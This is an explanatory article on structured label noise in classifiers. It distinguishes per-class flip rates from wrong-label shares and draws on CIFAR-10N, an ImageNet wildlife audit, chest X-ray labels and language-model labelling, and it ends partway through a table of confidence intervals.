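# Structured label noise: training classifiers when some classes are mislabelled far more often than others

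## Label noise and how its rate is counted for each class

A classifier sorts examples into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or chest scans into healthy and diseased. It learns to do this from a training set of examples, each labelled with a class. Some of those labels are usually wrong, which researchers call label noise. Most projects can't afford to have experts label a million images, so they hire untrained annotators online, or search the web for a keyword and use it as the label for every result. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

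The overall percentage of wrong labels doesn't show how the errors are distributed. People confuse trucks with cars far more often than with frogs, so wrong labels are concentrated in certain classes and between certain pairs of classes. This is called structured label noise. A dataset with 20% wrong labels overall may contain one class in which 40% of the examples are mislabelled and another in which none are.

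*Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) points out that any careful count must distinguish an example's observed label, which the dataset gives it, from its true label, which it should have. Noise changes only the observed label, so a truck labelled "automobile" still has the true label "truck".

### How a classifier learns its labels, wrong ones included

Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values. For each example, the network computes one score per class. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

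Training adjusts the network to lower a number called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the observed label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training therefore adjusts the network most strongly for examples whose labels have a low predicted probability. If such a label is wrong, the adjustment moves the network toward predicting the wrong class.

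A big enough network can eventually fit wrong labels too, by storing them case by case. This memorisation normally comes late in training. In the experiments of *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), wrong labels made up between 20% and 80% of the training set. After five passes through the data, the networks still predicted the true class for 83% to 96% of the mislabelled examples. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between the third and sixth passes. Memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth pass, and by the two-hundredth the networks reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on sums with some false answers went through the same two stages. They first gave the correct answer to nearly all the falsely answered sums, without ever having seen it, and learned the false answers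 afterwards.

Small-loss selection methods rely on this order. They train only on the examples the network fits most easily, assuming that those labels are correct. But in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learned the wrong labels before the right ones, on both arithmetic problems and handwritten digits. Those networks had only two or three layers, and each update used the whole training set instead of the small random batches common in practice. The usual order probably holds for most practical training, but it depends on how the training is done.

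### The transition matrix and the kinds of noise

The standard description of label noise is the transition matrix, T. The entry in row i, column j is the probability that an example of true class i is labelled j, so each row adds up to 1. The diagonal entry is the share of a class that is labelled correctly. The other entries in the row add up to the class's flip rate, which is the share of its true members that are mislabelled. The overall noise rate is the average of the flip rates, weighted by class size.

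*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) instead puts the true class in the columns of T, so a matrix copied from it into code that expects the true class in the rows will give the wrong noise rates. Checking whether the rows or the columns each add up to 1 shows which convention a matrix uses.

The matrices below all cover the same four classes, equal in size, and all have an overall noise rate of 30%. In uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, every class has the same flip rate and the wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes:

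| True class | truck | automobile | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| automobile | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The stated rate of uniform noise can be higher than the share of labels that are actually wrong. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) distinguishes two ways of generating this noise. One draws the new label only from the other classes, while the other draws it from all classes, so some of the relabelled examples keep their true label. With ten classes and a stated rate of 40%, the second method makes only 36% of the labels wrong.

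Class-dependent noise is the broader case. The chance of a wrong label depends on the true class but not on the particular example, and the rows may look like anything:

| True class | truck | automobile | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| automobile | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Structured noise is class-dependent noise that runs between similar classes, so that some classes have high flip rates and others almost none:

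| True class | truck | automobile | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| automobile | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Papers often call this last kind "asymmetric noise", but the term's meaning varies. Song and colleagues define it as noise in which every class has the same flip rate and only the spread of wrong labels over the other classes is uneven. The structured matrix above would not qualify under that definition, since automobiles have a flip rate of zero and trucks have one of 40%.

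With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the example as well as its class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. No single matrix can describe this, because each example in effect has its own row. Averaging those rows within each class still gives a T, but the average doesn't show that most of the errors are in the blurry scans. Class-dependent noise is therefore an approximation, and it is most accurate when annotators can't tell two classes apart in any picture, as is often true of non-experts labelling dog breeds.

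A common condition on T is diagonal dominance, which means that each true class is labelled correctly more often than it is labelled as any other single class. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, show why it matters. If the noise is class-dependent, every image has one definite true class, and a network reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy on the whole noisy distribution, then its probabilities for a photograph of a truck equal the truck row of T, here 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for automobile. Truck has the highest probability, so the prediction is correct. If the flip probability were above one half, the network would predict automobile, and even unlimited data with the same noise would not correct it.

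### Where these models came from

The simplest model of label noise has a single rate. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied how to learn a yes-or-no rule from examples that are sometimes mislabelled. Their illustration is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches. Occasionally a search misses hidden goods, or finds goods that a stranger slipped into an innocent traveller's suitcase. In their Classification Noise Process, the label is reversed with the same probability η, below one half, for every traveller.

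Under that assumption, it works to simply collect enough examples and pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. A rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers disagrees with the noisy answers at a rate of d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η, which equals η + d(1 − 2η). When η is below one half, this rate is smallest at d = 0, so the true rule has the fewest expected disagreements.

Angluin and Laird saw that choosing the rule that disagrees least with the data can fail when the noise rate varies. Suppose there are only two kinds of item, a and b, and the correct label for both is "yes". Item a makes up 10% of the data and has its label flipped with probability 0.6, while item b makes up 90% and has its label flipped with probability 0.48. The average noise rate is 49.2%, still under one half, and the true rule disagrees with the data equally often. The false rule "only b is a yes" disagrees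 just 47.2% of the time. It fits better because more than half of the labels for a are wrong, even though the average stays below one half because most items are b.

Frénay and Verleysen describe Lachenbruch's analysis of a straight boundary between two classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread. With plenty of data, label errors move the boundary only if the two classes have different error rates, and the difference between the rates determines how far it moves.

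*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives the two classes of a binary problem separate flip rates and proves general guarantees for learning under them. The guarantees require only that the two rates add up to less than 1, which for two classes is a weaker condition than diagonal dominance. For example, the flip rate could be 60% for positives and 10% for negatives. Most positives would then be mislabelled, but a true positive would still be four times as likely as a true negative to be labelled positive, and a method that knows the rates can use that difference.

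Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the approach to deep networks with many classes, using the full matrix T. To test it on noise of a known structure, they deliberately corrupted clean datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they relabelled some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swapped the labels of some cats and dogs. They chose these changes to imitate the mistakes people make between similar classes.

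According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), all but one of the papers that put asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 use this pattern, and it was still the standard recipe in *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025). The flip probability varies. Patrini and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.6 on CIFAR-10, while later papers mostly go no higher than 0.4, which keeps the matrix diagonally dominant.

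### The CIFAR-10 pattern, counted two ways

The CIFAR-10 training set holds 50,000 images, 5,000 of each class. With a flip probability of 0.4, about 2,000 trucks are mislabelled "automobile", 2,000 birds "airplane", 2,000 deer "horse", 2,000 cats "dog" and 2,000 dogs "cat". The flips are random, so each count is typically off by 35 or so. In total, about 10,000 labels are wrong, an overall noise rate of 20%, but five classes have a flip rate of 40% and the other five have none.

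So far we have grouped examples by their true class, but only the observed labels are visible in a noisy dataset. Grouping by observed label gives a second rate, the wrong-label share, which is the fraction of examples with a given label that do not belong to that class.

| Class | Flip rate | Images carrying the label | Of these, wrong | Wrong-label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 0% | 7,000 | 2,000 | 28.6% |
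| automobile | 0% | 7,000 | 2,000 | 28.6% |
| bird | 40% | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |
| cat | 40% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| deer | 40% | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |
| dog | 40% | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| frog | 0% | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| horse | 0% | 7,000 | 2,000 | 28.6% |
| ship | 0% | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| truck | 40% | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |

The noise rate of a class can be counted as the share of its true members that are mislabelled, or as the share of images with its label that belong to another class. Here 40% of trucks are mislabelled, although all 3,000 images labelled truck are correct. The mislabelled trucks make up 2,000 of the 7,000 images labelled automobile, while no automobiles are mislabelled. For six of the ten classes, one rate is zero and the other is not. The two rates are equal for cats and dogs, which swap equal numbers of images, and for frogs and ships, which have no label noise. The noise also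 leaves 7,000 images under some labels and 3,000 under others, although the true classes are all the same size.

Small changes to the recipe change these figures considerably. *Drainage* (2025) relabels cats as dogs but not dogs as cats. At a flip probability of 0.4, this lowers the overall noise rate from 20% to 16%, makes every "cat" label correct, and cuts the share of "dog" labels that are wrong from 40% to 28.6%. The usual recipe for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, puts the classes in groups of five and moves each class's flipped labels to the next class in its group. All 100 classes therefore have the same flip rate and the same share of wrong labels, unlike the classes in CIFAR-10. Under the usual recipes, "40% asymmetric noise" means 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100.

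Converting one rate to the other requires the sizes of the classes. Multiplying each row of T by the share of the data that truly belongs to that class gives what Frénay and Verleysen call the incidence-of-error matrix. Its entries sum to 1, and its off-diagonal entries sum to the overall noise rate. Dividing the sum of a row's off-diagonal entries by the row's total gives a flip rate, and doing the same for a column gives a wrong-label share.

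A low noise rate in a large class can make most of the labels for a small class wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show a disease, and annotators miss 10% of the diseased scans and wrongly flag 2% of the healthy ones. The "diseased" label then goes to 90 diseased scans and 198 healthy ones, so more than two thirds of the scans carrying it are healthy, although the overall noise rate is only about 2%. Frénay and Verleysen also warn that a low overall rate does not rule out a small class in which nearly every label is wrong.

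### Which rate a method needs

Loss correction uses T to change the training loss so that training on noisy labels gives the classifier that clean labels would give. It requires the flip rates and the classes that the flipped labels go to. In the "forward" version of Patrini and colleagues, the network's probabilities are passed through T before being compared with the observed label. Under the CIFAR-10 pattern, the corrected probability of seeing the label "automobile" is the network's probability for automobile plus 0.4 times its probability for truck. If the network gives truck a probability close to 1, the loss for the label "automobile" is about 0.92, whereas under plain cross-entropy it would be almost unlimited. The methods of Natarajan and colleagues also use flip rates. In practice these rates have to be estimated, since true labels are seldom available.

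Class-by-class small-loss selection requires the wrong-label share of each class. Gui and colleagues rank the examples within each observed label by loss and keep a quota of those with the lowest loss. They set the kept proportion a little below one minus the "noise rate" of the class. Because the ranking covers every example with a given label, this rate has to be the share of those examples that are wrongly labelled. In the CIFAR-10 pattern, the right quotas before the safety margin are 5,000 of the 7,000 images labelled automobile and all 3,000 of those labelled truck.

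Someone who confuses the two rates and selects images using the flip rates will keep all 7,000 images labelled "automobile", including 2,000 trucks, and discard 1,200 of the 3,000 correctly labelled trucks. The selected data then contain 1,800 trucks labelled "truck" and 2,000 labelled "automobile", so trucks lose the diagonal dominance they had in the original noisy dataset.

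## Why some classes are mislabelled far more often than others

Most wrong labels have a specific cause, such as two classes that look alike or a search engine that matches the wrong sense of a class name, and these causes affect some classes much more than others. Annotators who pick labels at random, by contrast, produce nearly uniform noise.

### Classes that look alike

Researchers usually add label noise to CIFAR-10 by deciding in advance which classes to confuse. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues collected human mistakes instead. They paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images, which are only 32 pixels square. Each job consisted of ten images and paid three cents. Three different workers did each job, so every image received three labels. The 747 workers took 47 seconds per job on average.

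CIFAR-10 already has trusted labels, so Wei and colleagues could count every mistake. Their dataset, CIFAR-10N, offers five sets of labels for the same images:

| Label set | Label given to each image | Overall noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | The majority label, or a random one of the three if all differ | 9.03% |
| Random 1 | The first label submitted | 17.23% |
| Random 2 | The second label submitted | 18.12% |
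| Random 3 | The third label submitted | 17.64% |
| Worst | A wrong label if any of the three is wrong, otherwise the true label | 40.21% |

A project that buys one label per image would get something like the Random sets, and one that buys three and takes a vote would get the Aggregate set. The Worst set is artificial, because building it requires knowing the true labels, but it shows how rarely the workers all made the same mistake. All three workers gave the same label to 60.27% of the images, and that label was correct for 59.79% of all images, so they agreed on a wrong label for only about 0.5%.

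Most classes are mislabelled mainly as one or a few similar classes, with the remaining errors spread thinly and fairly evenly over the rest. Workers labelled trucks as automobiles and automobiles as trucks about 25% to 30% of the time, though Wei and colleagues don't tie this figure to one label set. When workers mislabelled animals, they usually chose another animal. The thin, even part of the noise probably comes from careless workers. Wei and colleagues split the images at random into ten batches, which should have been about equally hard, yet in the Random 2 set 12.9% of the labels were wrong in the cleanest batch and 28.2% in the noisiest.

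Workers confused similar classes more often in one direction than the other. Every class has 5,000 images, but workers used "automobile" more often than "truck" and "horse" more often than "deer". This agrees with the usual recipe, except that workers also mistook some automobiles for trucks. Within each class, they made more errors on some kinds of picture than on others, so each class's error rate is an average.

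Wei and colleagues collected one label per image for CIFAR-100. They enlarged the pictures and asked workers to choose one of 20 groups, such as reptiles or trees, and then a class within it, with an example photograph of each class. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-100N, 40.20% of the labels are wrong. Nearly two thirds of these mistakes, or 25.60% of all labels, also put the image in the wrong group.

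Many of these mistakes are between classes that look alike. About 20% of the snake and worm images carry each other's label, and workers also confused foxes with wolves and sharks with whales, dolphins and trout. CIFAR-100 groups its classes by biology, so snakes and worms are in different groups. The usual recipe for adding label noise to CIFAR-100 moves labels only within a group, so it cannot produce confusions between groups, such as snakes with worms.

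For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most frequent label is a wrong one, so diagonal dominance fails for these three classes.

Each class has 500 images, but the workers used the label "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. So at least a third of the images labelled "man" belong to another class, and about 60% or more of the streetcars carry another label. Some of the "man" labels are defensible, because several photographs officially labelled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish.

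### Annotators who don't know the classes

Taking the majority of three workers' labels cut the noise in CIFAR-10 by half, because the workers knew what a truck looks like. Wei and colleagues found that a three-worker vote helped much less on CIFAR-100, where workers had trouble with classes that require some knowledge of biology, such as kinds of tree. Voting does little to correct these labels if none of the workers can tell an oak from a maple.

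The largest measured case concerns wild animals in ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers widely use to train and compare image classifiers. Members of the public, not specialists, checked its labels. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts with at least graduate-level training in the animals they judged to recheck all 269 wild animal classes. The experts examined the 50 images of each class in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, for a total of 13,450 images.

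One to three experts judged each image independently. The majority decided, and ties counted in favour of the existing label, so the error rates may be slightly too low. The experts agreed fairly well, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Overall, 12.3% of the images were wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and it varied much more between single classes. Among the bird classes, 65% had error rates below 5%, while 40% of the reptile classes had rates above 25%. In 16 of the 269 classes, at least half the images were wrong. These are some of the classes for which Luccioni and Rolnick describe the wrong images:

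| Class | Wrong-label share | What most of the wrong images show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 96% or 98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the Eurasian species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane (the bird) | 22% | Herons and egrets |

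Rock crab and tailed frog, each 96% wrong, complete the worst five. Luccioni and Rolnick write that five classes are more than 90% wrong, but their table shows only four, with the goldfinch at exactly 90%. They also give two figures for the black-footed ferret. In the text, 2 of its 50 images are correct (96% wrong), but the table gives 98%, which would leave 1 correct.

Luccioni and Rolnick think inexperience is probably the biggest cause of the errors. ImageNet's makers found candidate images through Google Image Search, which relies on the words that photographers attach to their pictures, and a photographer may have misidentified the animal. An annotator without training then has to spot the mistake. Cranes, herons and egrets are all tall wading birds, and few members of the public can reliably tell them apart. Centipedes are mislabelled more often because most people know insects and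 their relatives even less well, and may not know that centipedes are only distantly related to caterpillars.

Narrow classes are mislabelled more often than broad ones. In classes that name a single species, such as coho salmon, 15.5% of the images are mislabelled, compared with 9.2% in classes that cover several species, such as scorpion. An annotator may recognise an animal as a fox but get the species wrong.

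All the error rates in this audit are wrong-label shares, because the experts checked only the images that carry a given label and didn't search the rest of ImageNet for animals that should have carried it. The 22% for cranes therefore doesn't measure how many cranes carry another label. Many of the wrong crane images show the egret *Ardea alba*, which has its own ImageNet class, so each of them also adds to that class's flip rate.

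Other mislabelled images show species outside the 1,000 classes. A transition matrix has no row for these species, and relabelling can't fix the images, so someone has to remove or replace them.

### Common things in place of rare ones

Another reason the black-footed ferret was mislabelled is that few people ever photograph one, because the species is endangered and active at night. Domestic ferrets are common pets, and almost all of the wrong images show them inside houses. Luccioni and Rolnick suggest that the top search results for black-footed ferrets were pictures of domestic ones, which inexperienced annotators then accepted.

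Mislabelling only a tiny share of the domestic ferret photographs is enough to fill the rare animal's class with wrong images, as with the healthy and diseased scans in the first section.

Here "common" means common among the photographs a search returns. The goldfinch class refers to *Carduelis carduelis*, which lives in Europe, Africa and Asia and is not rare. Even so, 90% of its images are mislabelled, and most of those show the American goldfinch, a different species with a similar name. Of the mislabelled bird images in the audit, 71% show birds found in the United States. Luccioni and Rolnick point out that web search covers some parts of the world better than others, especially for searches in English.

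### Web search as the source of labels

A search engine matches words, so it makes mistakes that no human would make from looking at the animal. "Kit fox" is a species, but a kit is also a young fox of any kind, and 92% of the kit fox images show young foxes of other species. "Leaf beetle" is a family of beetles, but a search for it also finds other beetles on leaves, including ladybirds, which have their own ImageNet class. How common this error is depends on whether a class name has a second meaning, so two equally distinctive animals can have very different noise rates.

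Many of the large datasets on which researchers test methods for noisy labels also come from the web. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, describe how their makers built them:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Estimated overall noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M | The one class name found in the text around a picture on a shopping site | 38.5% |
| WebVision | Searches on Google Images and Flickr for the 1,000 ImageNet classes | 20% |
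| Food-101N | Searches for 101 dishes on Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor | 18.4% |
| ANIMAL-10N | Searches for ten animals, followed by labelling by 15 students | 8% |

Published noise rates for Clothing1M need careful reading. Wei and colleagues list the rate as 62% in the first version of their paper and 38% in the later version. The 62% figure is roughly the share of labels that are correct.

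These are overall rates, and noise can vary widely between classes. Clothing1M has separate classes for knitwear and sweaters, and for jackets and windbreakers, so a seller's choice of words can determine the label. ANIMAL-10N consists entirely of easily confused pairs, such as jaguar and cheetah or hamster and guinea pig, but it has the lowest noise of the four datasets. Its 15 annotators had an hour of training, which probably helped, although the animals are also much more familiar than rock crabs and night snakes.

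### Labels extracted from medical reports

Hospitals keep chest X-rays together with radiologists' reports, and a program can extract labels from the reports much more cheaply than radiologists can reread the images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and ChestXray14 among the large public datasets that take labels from reports.

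Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, checked ChestXray14, which holds 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The labelling program searched the reports for keywords and allowed for negations such as "no sign of". Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, took 50 random images for each label and judged whether the finding was visible. A permissive reading accepted any image that could plausibly show it, and a stricter reading was closer to normal clinical practice. The makers of ChestXray14 had also measured how well their program read reports, using reports from another collection. The table gives all three results as wrong-label shares:

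| Label | Image, permissive reading | Image, clinical reading | Reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 86% | 90% | – |
| Fibrosis | 54% | 74% | – |
| Pneumonia | 40% | 50% | 34% |
| Mass | 36% | 54% | 25% |
| Infiltration | 34% | 64% | 26% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 30% | 48% | 0% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 26% | 30% | 7% |
| Normal | 24% | 38% | 13% |
| Nodule | 24% | 36% | 4% |
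| Oedema | 24% | 60% | – |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| Consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or pus) | 20% | 34% | – |
| Pleural thickening | 16% | 48% | – |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hernia | 6% | 22% | – |

With 50 images per label, a rate near 25% could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. The gap between emphysema and hernia is far too large to be due to chance.

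The label "emphysema" went wrong in the same way as "kit fox". The word usually means a lung disease, but radiologists also write "subcutaneous emphysema" for air trapped under the skin. The program didn't separate the two, and 86% of the images labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin.

A class with a low wrong-label share can also contain a subgroup whose labels are much worse. Of the images labelled "pneumothorax", 80% showed a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. Among the images without a drain, 40% of the labels were wrong. Hernia has the lowest wrong-label share in the table by the permissive reading, but Oakden-Rayner came across many hernias in images that lacked the label. Its flip rate is unknown and may be high.

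For cardiomegaly, the program made no errors in reading reports, but 30% of the labels didn't match the images. Much of the noise in such labels therefore comes from reports that don't match their images. A radiologist may leave out a finding that the patient's doctor already knows about or doesn't need, and some reports state only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray. Such omissions would affect minor or long-standing conditions more than urgent ones.

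In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) measured this difference without using a labelling program. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the reports, and labelled the reports without seeing the images. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images.

Of the 165 images that showed atelectasis, 123 (75%) had a report that wasn't positive for it. With consolidation, the disagreement ran mostly the other way. Of the 148 reports that said it was present, 93 (63%) belonged to images that weren't positive for it. If the image readings are correct, 75% is the flip rate for atelectasis, and 63% is the share of positive consolidation labels that are wrong. Across twelve findings, the reports were negative for 59% of the positive image labels, and the images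 were negative for 40% of the positive report labels.

The image reading may not be correct, though. Before the senior radiologist stepped in, the two readers barely agreed about atelectasis on the images, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 (like alpha, kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). On the reports, their kappa was between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four most common findings. The senior radiologist noted that many signs are hard to interpret without the patient's history, which whoever writes the report usually has. The 75% probably reflects both errors in the report labels and doubt about what the images show.

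### Vague and overlapping definitions

The classes themselves can also cause this kind of doubt. In the ImageNet audit, the experts found 11.5% of the wildlife classes unclear and 11.9% overlapping with another class. "Cricket" has no single accepted meaning, and one class is named "hognose snake, puff adder, sand viper", which are different species. A meerkat is a kind of mongoose, but ImageNet has a class for each. It also has separate classes for "tusker", an elephant with long tusks, and "African elephant", although most tuskers are African elephants. An annotator who has to choose between two such classes can't be consistently right.

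But vague names can't explain the worst results in the audit. The experts found similar shares of the bird and reptile classes unclear (19.3% and 20.0%), yet the error rate for reptiles was nearly four times that for birds. A more likely explanation is that photographers and annotators know some of these animals better than others.

The harm from a missing definition is more obvious in MURA, a dataset of 40,561 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. Stanford radiologists marked each study as normal or abnormal while writing their usual reports, and the paper that introduced MURA didn't define "abnormal". When Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 cases, he found that the radiologists had marked as abnormal 92% of those with fractures, 85% of those with implanted hardware and 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Within the single class "abnormal", the flip rate was therefore 8% for fractures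 and 40% for degenerative disease. Perhaps some radiologists regarded worn joints as normal in older patients.

In these cases, unclear classes and wrong labels occur together. To test whether the definition causes the errors, a study has to change only the definition. Tai and Li (2026) did this in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, using labels written by a language model. They gave Llama-3.3-70B the written definitions from a study of political violence in Pakistan, asked it to sort news reports into twelve types of event, and compared its answers with the original human coders' labels.

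In a sample of 573 reports, two types did much worse than the rest:

| True type | Labelled correctly | Most frequent wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 42% | Assassination 30%, terrorism 12%, conventional attack 6% |
| Government attack on civilians | 46% | Government attack on armed groups 24%, violent political demonstration 14%, attack on the state 10% |

The flip rates are therefore 58% and 54%, but the wrong-label shares of the two types differ widely. The model seldom used "government attack on civilians", and only 15% of those labels were wrong. It used "other" too rarely and often wrongly. Tai and Li report an F1 score of 0.404 for "other", which combines the share of true members found with the share of labels that are correct. That works out to about 61% of the "other" labels being wrong. The sample held similar numbers of most types, so the wrong-label shares would be different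 in the full collection.

Tai and Li read the misclassified reports and found two faults in the definitions. The definition of "other" mostly described what the type was not, which gave the model little basis for choosing it. The definition of assassination required that the attackers had singled out the victim, but a note beside it allowed the label for any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li gave "other" positive conditions and repeated the targeting requirement in the note. On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score of "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. The model had been putting some riots under "other", and the score for riots also rose, from 0.725 to 0.771, although the definition of riots had not changed.

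The low rate for attacks on civilians had a different cause. Human coders had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants. Tai and Li did not change the definition of that class, because the problem was in the labels they were using as the truth. Part of the 54% flip rate therefore comes from the coders' inconsistency.

Tai and Li also examined politicians' statements about European Union summits, which coders sort into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame or plain description. The model used the fallback label, plain description, too often. It recognised 41 of 50 descriptive statements, a flip rate of 18%, but 29 of the 70 statements it labelled descriptive belonged in other categories, a wrong-label share of 41%. The category definitions contradicted each other on how to label sentences saying that Europe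 "must" or "should" do something.

People struggle with these definitions too. According to Tai and Li, the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published definitions reached about 0.43. The original coders had evidently learned rules that the published definitions don't include.

### Labels written by language models

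Language models now label many text datasets, and their errors are uneven for most of the reasons above. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared labels written by Llama-3-70B with artificial noise on SemEval, a collection of sentences in which the task is to name the relation between two things. About half of the model's labels were wrong, and the artificial noise was set to about the same overall rate. Each class had an error rate close to 50% under the artificial noise, while the model's error rates differed widely from class to class.

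A third set of labels came from 164 rules that experts wrote by hand, and only 16% of those labels were wrong. The model's mistakes were more like the rules' mistakes than like artificial noise, in that they followed real relationships between the classes. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern for examples linked in a network, where language models' wrong labels went to a few plausible alternatives.

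In some tasks, the typical error is to give no label at all. This can happen in named entity recognition, which means finding the names in a text and stating their type, such as chemical or disease. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examines model-written labels for several such datasets. On BC5CDR, which has only two types of name, most of the model's errors were missed names, and it seldom gave a name the wrong type. In a transition matrix, both classes flip mainly to "not a name". On NoiseBench, the mix of errors changed substantially with the wording of the instructions, and confusion between types was often common.

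Annotators also leave out labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), they labelled texts in several languages for what each text reveals about the speaker, such as being male, female or vegetarian. They worked through batches of more than 10,000 texts, and an expert later reviewed the cases where they and a language model disagreed. For eight of the nine labels, more than 90% of the labels they gave were correct. But they often found only about half of the texts that should have had a label, and they found more than 80% only for "male" and "female". Checking only the existing labels would therefore have made the dataset look nearly clean. In several cases the model found a label they had missed, such as for an Italian remark that something didn't look vegetarian.

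Different models also make different mistakes. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B classify 3,575 news sentences as factual, opinionated or mixed. The models' labels matched the most common choice of five human annotators on 66.8%, 71.1% and 62.7% of the sentences, respectively. All three agreed relatively well with the annotators on factual sentences but differed substantially from each other on mixed and opinionated ones.

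Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found similar confusions in three language models on SemEval. Tai and Li's new definition of "other" also helped a second model, Gemma-4-31B, with the reports from Pakistan. But the separate revision they wrote to suit Gemma on the summit statements raised Gemma's F1 score for shared credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029.

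## Measuring the noise rate of each class

### Checking a sample by hand

The most dependable way to measure label noise is to check some of the labels. Someone who can tell the classes apart takes a random sample of examples, decides the true class of each without looking at its label, and counts the labels that differ from those decisions.

A sample drawn from the whole dataset measures the overall noise rate well but reveals little about any one class. In the first section's example of 10,000 scans, only 288 are labelled "diseased", so a random sample of 300 would include about nine of them. The checker would find that about 2% of all labels are wrong, but could easily miss that more than two thirds of the "diseased" labels are wrong.

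The problem remains when all labels are equally common. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote criteria for the 16 categories of a widely used collection of scanned documents and then reviewed all 400,000 documents. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. A random sample of 320 documents would have put the overall rate between about 8% and 14%, but it would have included only about 20 per category. If 6 of 20 letters were wrong, the true rate could be from 15% to 52%.

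It is better to draw a fixed number of examples from each label. Say a checker looks at 30 images labelled "truck" and finds that 3 are not trucks. The estimated wrong-label share is 10%, and the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a count. For an error share p in a sample of n, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from 3.5% to 25.6%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.7% to 20.7%, and a negative error rate is impossible.

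| Wrong labels found | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
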